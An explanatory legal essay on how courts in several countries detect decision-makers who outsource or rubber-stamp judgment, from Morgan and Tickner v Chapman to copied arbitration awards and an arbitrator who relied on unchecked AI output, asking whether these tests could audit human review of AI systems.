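# How Courts Detect Outsourced Judgment, and Whether Their Tests Can Audit Human Oversight of AI

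## What it means to decide for oneself, and who checks it

In many legal systems, a court can annul a decision if the person empowered to make it adopted someone else's reasoning instead of thinking the case through. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court did this in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). He annulled an arbitrator's award because none of the precedents and articles behind its legal reasoning existed, and he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his task to an AI system without checking its output.

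Judges developed the idea of deciding for oneself long before AI, in disputes over whether an adviser, an official or a junior minister had really made the decision. Data-protection and AI rules often call for a person to review a machine's output, but that person can approve it without reading it, just as a minister can sign a file unread. Courts have worked for some ninety years on how to tell a real decision from a mere signature, so their methods are an obvious place to look for a way to check these reviewers.

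### Why it matters who did the thinking

Legal power usually belongs to a particular person or body. A legislature gives it to a minister or a board, and the parties to a contract give it to an arbitrator. In the Quebec case, the parties had to choose their arbitrator from an agreed list of ten names, and the Quebec Superior Court took it as obvious that they could expect the person they chose to make the decision.

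The best-known statement of the duty to decide for oneself comes from a dispute over stockyard fees in Kansas City. In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what market agencies there could charge for selling livestock. The statute required a "full hearing" first. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or looked at their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to employees of his department. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that if this was true, the agencies had not had the required hearing. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. By hearing he meant considering the evidence and argument, so an examiner could take the testimony and the agencies could argue in writing.

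Hughes rejected the argument that a court need only ask whether the evidence supported the findings, which is a version of the objection that a borrowed answer harms nobody if it is right. He replied that courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume that the official weighed the evidence and reached those findings conscientiously. If nobody with the power to decide weighed the evidence, a court has no judgment to defer to. The government also had a practical worry that if a party could attack an order merely by alleging that an official had deliberated too little, officials would have to testify about how carefully they had deliberated, and administration might stall. Hughes sent the case back so that the lower court could find out what the Secretary had done. Two years later, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court held the order void because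 the agencies had not had the full hearing that the statute required.

Judges also connect the duty with writing reasons. Sheehan quoted a remark by Quebec's Court of Appeal that anyone who judges cases knows how often trying to justify a first impression shows it to be wrong. If that is right, writing is part of deciding, and an arbitrator who leaves the reasons to someone else misses a chance to change his mind. Sheehan also quoted the law professor Richard Re, who holds that the court giving a judgment must justify it itself, and that it is not enough that somebody could.

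How much thought the duty requires is harder to specify. Australian judges have come closest to defining it, in a case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. In July 1994 Robert Tickner, the federal Minister for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Affairs, banned the bridge's construction for 25 years to protect a significant Aboriginal area. He could lawfully do this only after he had "considered" a report he had commissioned from Professor Cheryl Saunders and the roughly 400 written representations from the public attached to it. His adviser read the representations and told him that the report reflected them adequately.

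In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia held that this was not enough. They upheld the quashing of the ban for this reason and because the public notice inviting representations had described the area too vaguely. Each judge explained what "consider" means. Chief Justice Black said it involved "an active intellectual process" directed at the document in question. Justice Burchett thought the Minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues" by understanding the facts and contentions in the papers and then evaluating them. Justice Kiefel added that he had to appreciate who was making each argument. After that, he could give each argument whatever weight he liked.

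Courts have applied these definitions beyond statutes that use the word "consider". In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), a challenge to two visa cancellations, the Federal Court of Australia identified an "active intellectual process" as the common core of the three passages. It then applied that standard to a power that did not depend on any statutory list of things to consider. The court did not require a decision-maker's reasons to mention every piece of evidence or every contention.

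Indian courts call much the same requirement "application of mind", meaning the decision-maker's own consideration of the facts, arguments and law of the case. They call its absence "non-application of mind". The phrase is useful outside India too, because it fits judges and arbitrators as well as ministers, whether or not they reached the right result.

### Five failures that look alike

Suppose a statute empowers a city's licensing officer to revoke a tavern's licence after considering the owner's reply to complaints about noise.

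If the officer passes the matter to a deputy and the deputy decides it, that is delegation, which is lawful if the statute allows it. If the mayor calls to demand the revocation and she obeys, she has acted under dictation, even if she read every page and formed her own view, because she did not act on that view. If the deputy drafts a revocation and the officer signs it without examining it, perhaps because the deputy is usually right, she has rubber-stamped it, even though nobody ordered her to sign.

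Rigid adherence to a policy is different because the officer may do all the reading herself. Her office's policy is to revoke a licence after the third complaint, and she refuses to consider whether this tavern deserves an exception. Having the policy is fine, but as Justice Gummow put it in a 1987 immigration case that the Federal Court of Australia quoted, the decision-maker must "be ready in a proper case to depart from any applicable policy". Finally, she might paste the police's submission into her reasons as if the words were her own. Unlike the other faults, this unattributed copying need not involve any failure to decide. It may mean that nobody weighed the owner's side, or that the officer weighed it, agreed with the police and saw no point in rewriting a clear document.

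The distinctions matter because a defense that answers one complaint may not answer another. In the stockyards case, Hughes explained that if the Assistant Secretary had heard the argument, found the facts and made the order, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could lawfully delegate the job. Permission to delegate would not have answered the agencies' complaint, which was that the Secretary took responsibility for the order without hearing the argument, while the Assistant Secretary heard it but took no responsibility for the order.

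In practice, the labels "delegation" and "rubber-stamping" overlap. In a single sentence, Sheehan found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had given up his role of reviewing the result.

### Where help ends

Courts allow decision-makers to have help. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1936 that subordinates could sift and analyse evidence. The Quebec Superior Court likewise had no objection to researchers, clerks, help with translation or citations, or notes prepared by the parties' lawyers, so long as the person who makes the decision remains responsible for writing it.

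The bridge case shows the limits of such help. Chief Justice Black thought that Tickner's staff could have sorted the 400 representations into categories and grouped those in common form. They could also have checked that technical documents were what they purported to be, and in some cases summarised legal or financial material. He did not rule out summaries of some of the representations, but others used photographs to make their point, and the Minister had to see those. The ban failed because the Minister was required to consider the representations and instead considered a report, relying on his adviser's opinion that it "reflected" them.

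The judges differed slightly on how much help a minister may accept. Burchett allowed help in finding out what the papers contained, but not reliance on other people's assessment of their worth. Kiefel was stricter. She wrote that a Minister who had only a summary would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations. In 2017 the Federal Court of Australia noted that she seemed to differ from her colleagues. It saw no legal bar, at least for the visa power, to summaries that were accurate and sufficiently comprehensive. That position seems more workable, although it leaves a minister dependent on whoever judges what counts as sufficient.

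Insisting on personal consideration can also harm the people it is meant to serve. Bedford and Billings, in *Tickner v Chapman (1995) 57 FCR 451*, describe some of the material before Tickner as sacred information supplied by certain Ngarrindjeri women. Two appendices came in sealed envelopes with a note that men should not read them. Tickner respected the note, and his adviser, a woman, read the appendices and assured him that they contained nothing at odds with the report. Black held that this, too, fell short, because the statute contained no exception for secrets that tradition kept from one sex. Women in that position had to choose between letting a male minister read the material and leaving it out of their case for protection.

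Tickner's duty was unusually strict because his statute barred him from delegating it. Normally, officials may exercise a minister's powers, and the minister answers for what they do. This rule is named after *Carltona*, a 1943 English case in which Lord Greene explained that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".

Some powers fall outside that rule. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order for the detention without trial of Gerry Adams, later the president of Sinn Féin. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted for both attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion, written for the Attorney General, which said that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered such an order personally. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had done so. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020),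 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the order invalid and quashed the convictions.

Lord Kerr reached that result mainly from the wording of the legislation. One paragraph gave the Secretary of State the power to make a detention order, and a separate paragraph allowed junior ministers to sign it, a division that made little sense if junior ministers could also make the order. He also considered the seriousness of detaining people without trial, possibly indefinitely, and whether the Secretary of State could feasibly consider each order personally. A later Secretary of State had done so. By contrast, when the courts allowed junior ministers to set minimum terms for prisoners serving life sentences, there had been 274 mandatory life-sentence cases to consider in a single year.

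In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the British government calls the judges' interpretation "erroneous" and explains that two clauses of the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would treat an order made by a junior minister as the Secretary of State's own. The government was still pressing for the bill in the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 19th May 2026* (2026). So even who must personally consider a decision can still be in dispute half a century after it was made.

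### Three routes to a reviewing court

How a decision can be challenged depends on who made it. Ministers and other officials face judicial review, in which a court checks whether they acted lawfully. In the bridge case, Burchett said the court's task was to supervise legality without reconsidering the facts. Australian lawyers often argue that an official failed to give a case "proper, genuine and realistic consideration", but the Federal Court of Australia warned that this phrase can lead judges beyond that limit, from asking whether the official thought about the case to asking whether they agree with his conclusion. Canadian courts commonly ask on judicial review whether the decision was reasonable.

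A party can normally appeal a judge's decision to a higher court, which may consider whether the judge was right. The higher court has more freedom to review questions of law than findings of fact. In Canada, it corrects errors of law but overturns findings of fact only for a clear and decisive error. A party who suspects that the judge did not think for herself can therefore challenge both the decision and how she reached it.

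Courts have much less room to review arbitration awards. The parties have agreed to accept the arbitrator's answer, and a court can annul an award only on a short list of grounds. In Quebec these include an invalid arbitration agreement, a breach of the agreed procedure and a conflict with public policy. Bad reasoning is not a ground, so an award can stand even if it is surprising or legally questionable. A procedural breach must be important and put the integrity of the process in question. This materiality requirement excludes formal irregularities that could not have affected the outcome.

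Whether the arbitrator personally decided the case matters unusually much in arbitration, because the loser cannot challenge an award simply by arguing that it was wrong. In the Quebec case, the challengers also argued that the arbitrator had misapplied the law on time limits. Sheehan rejected that argument because an error of law would not have been a ground for annulment, but he annulled the award because the arbitrator had not done his own deciding. He added that a correct or reasonable decision might survive the same lapse on appeal or judicial review, but left that question open.

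## How courts infer a thought process they cannot see

Whichever route a challenger takes, she has to prove something about the thinking of another person, such as a minister or an arbitrator, who seldom gives evidence. Courts start by assuming that the decision-maker did the job properly. The challenger has to displace that assumption, usually with indirect evidence such as documents, dates, drafts and sometimes the decision-maker's silence.

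### The benefit of the doubt

Lawyers call this assumption the presumption of regularity. Kranz explains in *When Government Gets It Right* (2025) that US courts ordinarily trust a government agency's account of how it reached a decision, what material it relied on and why it decided as it did. One justification is respect for another branch of government, whose officers swear an oath just as judges do. Another is trust in the character of high officials. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that courts assume cabinet officers, like judges, to be "men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

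The presumption matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because it then decides who loses. Australian challengers also carry the burden of proof, and in the 2017 visa case that burden decided one of the arguments. Mr Carrascalao, one of the two men who had lost their visas, alleged that the Minister had paid only "lip service" to a letter from his solicitor. The Federal Court of Australia agreed that the Minister had not given proper thought to the case as a whole, but it rejected this narrower complaint. The letter and its enclosures were short, officials had summarised them, and Carrascalao did not say that the summary was inaccurate. The Minister won this point without proof that he had thought about the letter, because Carrascalao had not proved otherwise.

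Officials can still lose the benefit of the doubt. In the first stockyards ruling, the US Supreme Court held that the Secretary's description of his procedure was not conclusive. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over an interstate highway through a park, the Court said that the presumption did not shield an official from "thorough, probing, in-depth review". *Supreme Court construes Parkland Statutes and delineates role of courts* (1971), in the Environmental Law Reporter, described this guidance as no less important than the ruling's protection of parks. The hard part is deciding what a judge may examine in such a review.

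### Why courts seldom ask the person who knows

The obvious way to learn how an official reached a decision is to question him on the stand. The market agencies did this in the stockyards dispute. After the 1936 ruling, the Secretary of Agriculture answered written questions and testified, as did several of his assistants, according to the US Supreme Court's 1938 opinion. When that opinion struck down his order, he set new rates for the years in dispute, and the agencies challenged those too. The trial court let their lawyers question him at length about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. His testimony showed that he had handled an enormous record much as a judge would and had conferred several times with the examiner who heard the evidence.

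Frankfurter nevertheless wrote in 1941 that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that an official doing similar work deserved the same respect. Since then, the losing party has rarely been able to ask the person who decided the case whether he "heard" it, even though he has been required to do so since 1936.

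Courts may lose less than it seems by not having the official's own account. An official who had skimmed the file would be unlikely to admit it, and he might honestly remember having been thorough. In the visa case, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that the Minister may have believed his own statement that he had given everything full consideration. It still found against him because he had not had enough time to do so.

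American courts now normally judge a decision by the explanation the official gave and the record he had at the time. Under the exception from *Overton Park*, officials who took part in a decision may have to testify about it, but if they made findings at the time, the challenger must first make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how much a challenger can prove without questioning the person in charge. The US Supreme Court was reviewing a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce said he was responding to a Justice Department request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. These pages showed that the Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint of an interest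 in voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and saw his own task as finding "the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and another part of the Justice Department. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers expressed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the request letter.

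The trial judge had ordered the Secretary to testify under oath before trial, but he never did. Without that testimony, Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back to the department. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before struck down a decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of any policy can allege bad motives, and that judges who consider such allegations invite endless disputes over documents.

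The Secretary of Commerce had plainly made up his own mind early, so his fault was giving a false reason rather than failing to think. A 2026 case about cancelled humanities grants came closer to outsourced judgment. Katersky and Charalambous reported in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) that Judge Colleen McMahon found that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had lacked authority to make the cuts, for which they had used ChatGPT. This time the official did face questions. Michael McDonald, who had been acting chair of the grant-making agency, was deposed in January 2026, and ACLS, an association of scholarly societies that was among the challengers, has published the deposition. An email he had sent to the DOGE staff is better evidence, because he wrote it while the decision was still open and there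 was no lawsuit to prepare for. The Authors Guild, another challenger, quotes him as telling them "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding".

### A minister who gave no evidence

Most challengers have no such email. In the 1996 Douglas case, which the Federal Court of Australia described in its 2017 judgment, the challengers' evidence was the dates of events and the minister's absence from court.

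The case arose under the same heritage statute as the Hindmarsh Island bridge case. The Minister had to consider the public's representations personally, and Mr and Mrs Douglas argued that he had made an order protecting an area without doing so. The Minister wrote in his reasons that he had obtained a report with the representations attached. He did not testify, but his adviser, Mr McLaughlin, who had read the representations on his behalf, testified that the Minister normally read everything.

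The rest of the evidence made that hard to accept here. Reading the representations would have taken some days. The only set was in the Minister's office, McLaughlin had been working on it over Easter, and nothing indicated that the Minister was there before 5 April. The Minister made the order the next day. He had not discussed the representations with McLaughlin and had no other apparent way to learn what was in them. After McLaughlin's cross-examination, the trial judge adjourned the case so that the Minister could add to his evidence, but the Minister added nothing.

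The judge thought the matter "close to the borderline" but found that the Minister had not considered the representations. On appeal, the three judges who had decided the bridge case agreed. The critical factor was the strong suggestion that the Minister had not had enough opportunity to read the papers. Because of McLaughlin's testimony, they gave the Minister's written reasons no weight.

The judges were careful about what they inferred from the Minister's failure to testify. Under the rule in *Jones v Dunkel*, a 1959 Australian case, a court can draw an inference more confidently if a party who could have contradicted it fails, without explanation, to give evidence. But other evidence must already support the inference, because the failure is not itself proof against that party. The Douglases would have lost if they had shown only that the Minister did not testify.

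This reasoning depends on the silent person having been free to speak. A judge does not normally testify about her own judgment, whether she laboured over it or signed a clerk's draft, so her silence does not show which she did. The same is true of an American cabinet officer whose lawyers rely on the 1941 ruling. Courts can hardly hold officials' silence against them when the law protects them from questioning.

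### Failing to think, or seeming to

The Australian judges were trying to establish whether the Minister had in fact failed to consider the papers. Some courts instead ask how the matter would look to a sensible outsider. In *DJP v DJO* (2025), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the setting aside of an arbitration award that reused long passages from two related awards. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon explained that the court had to ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would reasonably suspect that the arbitrators had reached a conclusion, or were leaning towards one, before they knew all the evidence and arguments. The court did not have to find a real danger that they had closed their minds.

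This is easier to prove, partly because a reasonable suspicion takes less evidence than a finding of fact. It also makes some gaps in the evidence unimportant. Nobody knew what had passed between the three arbitrators, or whether two of them realised that the third, who presided, had drawn on awards from cases in which they had played no part. Menon said that nothing turned on this. (He did add that if the two had not known, it was puzzling that they had missed the errors in the draft.)

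The observer test also weakens a defense that might otherwise succeed. The companies that had won the arbitration argued that the copying was only a "short cut", a quick way to express conclusions the arbitrators had properly reached. That could well be true, since busy people do reuse their own wording for views they still hold. If the court had needed to find out what the arbitrators actually thought, it would have had to take this possibility seriously. But an outsider reading the award cannot tell whether the arbitrators took a short cut or had closed their minds, and can reasonably suspect that they had closed their minds. The companies also tried to explain away each flaw separately. The court considered the flaws together, because the other side had offered them as evidence of a single failure in how the arbitrators worked.

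A court applying this test never learns whether the arbitrators thought about the case. Menon said expressly that he was not suggesting bad faith. The court can annul a conscientious arbitrator's award because it looks borrowed, and it will uphold a lazy arbitrator's award if he hides the evidence. This may be fair to the parties, because an arbitration that looks fair is part of what they agreed to. The test is less useful for measuring how often the people checking an AI system's output really exercise judgment. Reasonable suspicion would justify looking more closely at a reviewer, but a count of suspicious approvals would not show how many approvals were given without thought.

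### Putting the inference into odds

When a court does try to establish what happened, it weighs signs against a starting assumption. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the arithmetic for doing this:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds that the decision-maker outsourced the judgment, before anyone looks at the sign. The likelihood ratio is how common the sign is among outsourced decisions divided by how common it is among genuine ones. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds once the sign is known.

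Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, that officials outsourced 100 and thought through the other 900, so the prior odds of outsourcing are 1 to 9. A telltale error appears in 40% of the outsourced decisions and 2% of the genuine ones, which makes it 20 times as likely under outsourcing. The error therefore appears in 40 outsourced decisions and 18 genuine ones, giving posterior odds of 20 to 9. Finding it raises the probability of outsourcing from 10% to about 69%, which is more likely than not, but a court that annulled every decision with this error would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

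The presumption of regularity works like low prior odds, and judges in the United States have recently been raising them. Just Security, in *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, counted 90 cases by March 2026 in which courts had expressed distrust of the federal government's factual statements during President Trump's second term. In one, the government said mass layoffs at the Department of Education were meant to improve efficiency. The judge compared this with officials' public statements about shutting the department down and ordered the government to produce more of its internal material. ProPublica quotes a judge who wrote that the presumption "no longer holds" for the Justice Department. The Supreme Court has not gone that far. But in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), about the attempted firing of a Federal Reserve governor, Roberts repeated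 the line from the census case that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are ...", which Just Security considers significant.

If the prior odds in the invented example were even, the same error would give odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. So a judge's general view of a government can matter as much as the evidence about a particular decision. Relying on that view is reasonable when the same people are involved, but somewhat unfair to an official whose colleagues caused the bad reputation.

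Parties often agree that a sign is present but disagree about its likelihood ratio. In a 1941 case, the Secretary's new stockyard rates were the same as the old ones. Justice Owen Roberts complained in dissent that the examiner had left almost every cost finding unchanged, down to the fourth decimal place. He thought the Secretary had plainly ignored years of change in the market. Frankfurter thought an official could study the new evidence and still arrive at the old figures. The Secretary had noted that fewer animals were coming to market and that more came by truck, but he also believed that the market was overstaffed and that the agencies' actual spending was therefore a poor guide to reasonable rates. The justices disagreed about how often unchanged figures would appear if an official had done his job.

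The formula also helps to explain the treatment of silence in the Douglas case. Suppose ministers who did not read the papers are three times as likely to stay away from court as those who did (this number is also invented). Starting from odds of 1 to 9, silence alone raises the probability that the minister did not read the papers to only 25%. Combined with the error in the earlier example, it raises the probability from 69% to 87%. The formula does not match the Australian rule exactly, because it gives silence a little weight even when there is no other evidence for it to strengthen.

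Multiplying the ratios for several signs works only if the signs are independent, both among outsourced decisions and among genuine ones. Haste and copying are not independent. An official with an hour left before a deadline may read the file, make up her mind and then paste in somebody else's paragraphs because she has no time to write her own. Suppose that copying and haste are each 20 times as common in outsourced decisions as in genuine ones. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, multiplying by both ratios gives odds of 400 to 9 that the decision was outsourced, or 98%. But once we know that an official copied, we should expect her to have been in a hurry even if she did her own thinking. The ratio for haste therefore has to compare outsourced and genuine decisions that both contain copied text. If haste is only one and a half times as common among the outsourced ones, the odds are 30 to 9, or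 77%.

The Singapore court was therefore right to read the signs together, since several innocent explanations combined can be much less plausible than any one alone. But a court should also check whether one ordinary cause, such as a deadline, would have produced all the signs. Nobody has measured these ratios for ministers or arbitrators, and the judges in these cases did not put numbers on their inferences.

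### Reasons written after the decision

Much of the evidence in these cases consists of written reasons, and people often write their reasons after making up their minds. A judge may know by the end of a hearing who should win and spend the next month writing the justification. If so, a court cannot establish whether the judge weighed the case solely from whether the reasons were copied or original. The "short cut" defense in Singapore was a version of this objection.

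Australian judges gave the Minister's reasons no weight in the Douglas case, and in the visa case they treated them as claims to be tested. The Minister had signed statements, drafted by his department, that he had "considered", "noted" or "accepted" one matter after another. The court said these were not mere formulas and that each should mean he had actually formed that view. Forming a view takes time, so the judges could compare the number of statements with the time he had.

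Courts also do not require officials to have their reasons before they choose a policy. In the census case, Roberts saw nothing improper in a cabinet secretary taking office with a policy in mind and asking lawyers to find a legal basis for it. He objected because the stated reason had played almost no part in the decision. Officials must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine the real justification, and accepting an invented one would defeat that purpose.

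Menon's further answer was that the text a person starts from can influence what he decides. He thought an observer would suspect the arbitrators of anchoring, an unconscious tendency to stick to an earlier conclusion without reconsidering it in light of new information. This fits the Quebec judges' remark that writing out a first impression often shows it to be wrong. Menon's answer is less persuasive if the arbitrator had firmly decided before he opened the old file. Menon also took his account of anchoring from an earlier judgment, not from psychological experiments.

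The objection is strongest against officials who offer their reasons as proof that they thought. A competent assistant or an AI system can supply a fluent, balanced draft whether or not the person signing it has read the file, so a good text is little evidence either way. Mistakes can be much more informative. The Singapore award discussed calculations by one of the parties that nobody had presented in that arbitration, and it is difficult to see how arbitrators who were thinking about the case would have written that.

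## Copied text as evidence

Copying is one of the easier signs to prove, because anyone with both documents can compare them. It is much less clear what copying proves about the copier's thinking. The Singapore courts annulled an award in which the arbitrators had copied about half the text from earlier awards. In Canada and England, appeal courts refused to overturn judgments for copying, even though the judges had taken around nine-tenths of the text from the winning side's lawyers.

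### An award written over an older one

The Singapore case, *DJP v DJO*, began with a contract that DJO, a company that manages freight railways in India, signed with a consortium of three companies in 2015. The Indian government raised minimum wages in January 2017, and in March 2020 the contractors asked DJO to cover the extra cost under a clause about changes in legislation. DJO replied that another clause already used a formula to adjust payments for labour costs. It also said the claim was too late because the three-year limitation period had expired, the contractors had sent some 40 monthly bills without mentioning the claim, and the contract required notice within 28 days.

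Two other consortiums had brought similar claims against DJO under separate contracts. Dipak Misra, a former Chief Justice of India, presided over all three arbitrations, but the other two arbitrators in this one did not sit on the other tribunals. By the end of August 2023 those tribunals had ruled largely for the contractors, and in November this tribunal did the same.

DJO could compare the awards because it had been a party to all three cases. Arbitration is confidential, and the Singapore Court of Appeal noted that this makes copying from another award far harder to detect. DJO counted 278 copied paragraphs out of 451, while the contractors accepted at least 212. In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *DJO v DJP and others* (2024), the first ruling on DJO's challenge, Judge Simon Thorley saw no need to settle the number. He found that the tribunal had taken an earlier award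 as a template and tried to "massage" it to fit the new dispute.

The copied text fitted the new case badly. The arbitrators quoted the price-adjustment clause from the wrong contract, so they used the wrong coefficients and relied on Ministry of Labour data instead of the Reserve Bank of India data that the right contract used. They decided interest and costs under India's arbitration statute, although the arbitration had its legal seat in Singapore and Singapore law governed both questions. They cited about 60 legal authorities that neither side had raised. In several places they took a lawyer's arguments from an earlier arbitration and attributed them, nearly word for word, to a different lawyer in this one.

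The arbitrators also missed an argument. In the earlier arbitrations DJO had relied on the 28-day deadline. This time it added that the contractors had not kept the records of their extra costs that the same clause required. The arbitrators summarised DJO's position in essentially the old terms, left out the point about records, and took most of their analysis of the clause from the old awards. For DJO this was arguably worse than a misquoted formula, because a party that complains of copying usually means that nobody listened to its case.

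### Why the "short cut" defense failed

The contractors' claim that the copying was only a short cut had more support than these errors suggest. The three disputes raised many of the same issues, and the tribunal had written 169 new paragraphs, including its treatment of DJO's new arguments about the limitation period and the monthly bills. The contractors also argued that every mistake was harmless. They said that the extra authorities stood for established principles, that the misquoted clause had no bearing on the result, and that Indian and Singapore law on interest and costs did not differ materially. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administered the arbitration, had also scrutinised and approved the award.

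Thorley accepted part of this. He thought the word "plagiarism" missed the point because it suggests dishonesty, whereas these arbitrators had apparently copied to save work and thought it acceptable. He held that copying alone did not invalidate an award, and that a court had to look at the nature, extent and effect of the copying. But he could imagine no clearer indication of a closed mind than an award that presented old submissions under a new lawyer's name. The ICC's approval did not save the award. That approval is awkward for anyone who relies on a second reader to catch copying, because the ICC gave it despite visible references to an Indian statute in a Singapore arbitration.

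The Court of Appeal upheld Thorley's decision in April 2025. Chief Justice Menon saw little in the award to suggest that the arbitrators had reasoned through the case before copying the old text. Most of the new analysis appeared between copied paragraphs. The arbitrators had resolved every shared issue the same way as in the earlier decisions, even where DJO had changed its argument. Menon also asked how the parties and the other two arbitrators would have reacted if Misra had announced at the outset that he would draw on earlier decisions in which they had played no part, and he evidently did not think they would have agreed.

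Menon also objected that the arbitrators had relied on material from outside the case, which the parties had no chance to argue about. This objection holds even if the arbitrators thought hard. Misra could not easily have given the parties that chance. As Thorley pointed out, the earlier award came out only after the hearings in this case had ended, and Misra owed the parties to the earlier arbitration a duty of confidence. His two colleagues had no direct access to the earlier cases.

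Misra was entitled to reach the same result in similar cases. In an earlier Singapore case, *CNQ v CNR*, a single arbitrator decided two disputes between the same parties and resolved the common issues the same way. The losing side accused him of prejudging the second dispute, and the court disagreed. He had let both sides address his first award and explained how the two disputes were alike and how they differed.

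Thorley had referred to the arbitrators only as Judges A, B and C. The Court of Appeal named them. In *Copy-Paste Verdicts* (2025), the law firm Stephenson Harwood calls this decision unusual but useful to companies choosing an arbitrator.

### Where the words came from

Rajah & Tann Asia, whose partners had represented the contractors, describes the appeal in *Copying of Awards from Parallel Arbitrations* as apparently the first of its kind in the Commonwealth. With so little precedent, Menon explained how courts should approach copied awards in general, starting with the source.

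An adjudicator who copies one party's submissions raises the worry that he has adopted that party's position without thinking about it. An adjudicator who weighs both cases will normally summarise each and test its strengths and weaknesses, and what he writes will rarely resemble advocacy. Copying from a textbook or an article without credit is unprofessional, but the losing party will find it hard to show that the copying was unfair to them.

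If an adjudicator copies from a related award, much depends on which passages are reused. An undisputed account of the facts may be unobjectionable if it is relevant to the new case. Passages that address disputed points or have nothing to do with the new case are more troubling. A court should also ask whether the two arbitrations had the same parties and arbitrators, because if they did not, some of the people involved will never have seen the source.

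A judge can go wrong even when copying his own text. Menon had dealt with this a decade earlier in the Singapore High Court's *Yap Ah Lai v Public Prosecutor* (2014). Yap was 72 when he tried to smuggle 161.4 kg of cigarettes into Singapore. He pleaded guilty, and a district judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison for evading excise duty. The judge had given another offender the same sentence and used exactly the same words for his analysis, although the two cases differed in material ways.

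Menon could not tell which judgment the judge had written first. In a passage that Thorley later quoted, he said that a reasonable observer would think the judge had not properly applied his mind in either case. The judge seemed to have picked out what the two cases had in common and decided them as if nothing else mattered. Menon reconsidered the sentence himself and reduced it. Although the judge had not outsourced anything to another person, he had presumably done his thinking once, about one offender or about smugglers in general, and had not done it again for Yap.

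In *Lim Chee Huat v Public Prosecutor* (2019), a trial judge in Singapore had convicted a man of a drug offence, and his written grounds reproduced much of the prosecution's closing submissions, including a typing error. On appeal, Justice Aedit Abdullah of the High Court held that these grounds could not be said to contain any decision by the trial judge. He gave them no deference, examined the evidence himself and reached the same result. In December 2024, Abdullah published his judgment in another appeal, *Ler Chun Poh v Public Prosecutor* (2024), mainly because he had serious concerns that the trial judge had adopted the prosecution's submissions without analysing them.

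A copied typing error is good proof of copying if anybody denies it. But people overlook typing errors even in documents they read with care, so the error in Lim's case is weak evidence of whether the judge weighed the prosecution's argument. The clause from the wrong contract is much better evidence of whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment, because if he had tried to apply its formula to the contract in front of him, he would have had good reason to notice that the two did not match.

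### Judgments that survived heavier copying

Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage during his birth at a British Columbia hospital in May 2001. His mother's uterus had ruptured, and the staff took 23 minutes to deliver him when he needed to be delivered within 10 to 15. After a 30-day trial, Justice Joel Groves held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million.

The trial judge's decision in *Cojocaru* ran to 368 paragraphs. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he copied 321 of them almost verbatim, without attribution, from the written closing submissions of the plaintiffs' lawyers. He wrote 40 himself, and the other seven mixed his words with theirs. Some of his changes only replaced "it is submitted" with "I have concluded".

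British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial by two to one. The majority thought that copying on this scale was strong enough evidence to displace the presumption that the judge had decided independently and impartially. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that judges do not have to be original, so the only question was whether the copying showed that Groves had not put his mind to the case. She thought the judgment as a whole showed that he had. He had rejected some of the family's submissions, discussed several issues, stated his final conclusions in his own words, and awarded a different sum from the one the family wanted.

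The Supreme Court then found that Groves had got much of the case wrong. It dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants, leaving one obstetrician liable for not explaining the risk of a rupture well enough to obtain the mother's informed consent. For example, Groves had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly to signs of the rupture, although the evidence showed that the staff could not have delivered the baby in time to prevent the damage.

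A judge can think hard and still be wrong, so the Court was right to treat error and inattention as separate questions. But all four findings it overturned favoured the side whose text Groves had copied. An independent judge would have tested that side's account of causation against the defendants' evidence, and McLachlin seems too confident that Groves did.

The English case involved even more copying. The trading firm IG Markets sued a father and son, the Crinions, over trades that had lost more than €2 million (UK Human Rights Blog, *Electronic plagiarism?*, 2013). The son said his father had opened the accounts without his authority, and the father said a company had done the trading, not he personally. Judge Simon Brown believed neither of them and turned the Word file of the closing submissions by IG's barrister into his judgment.

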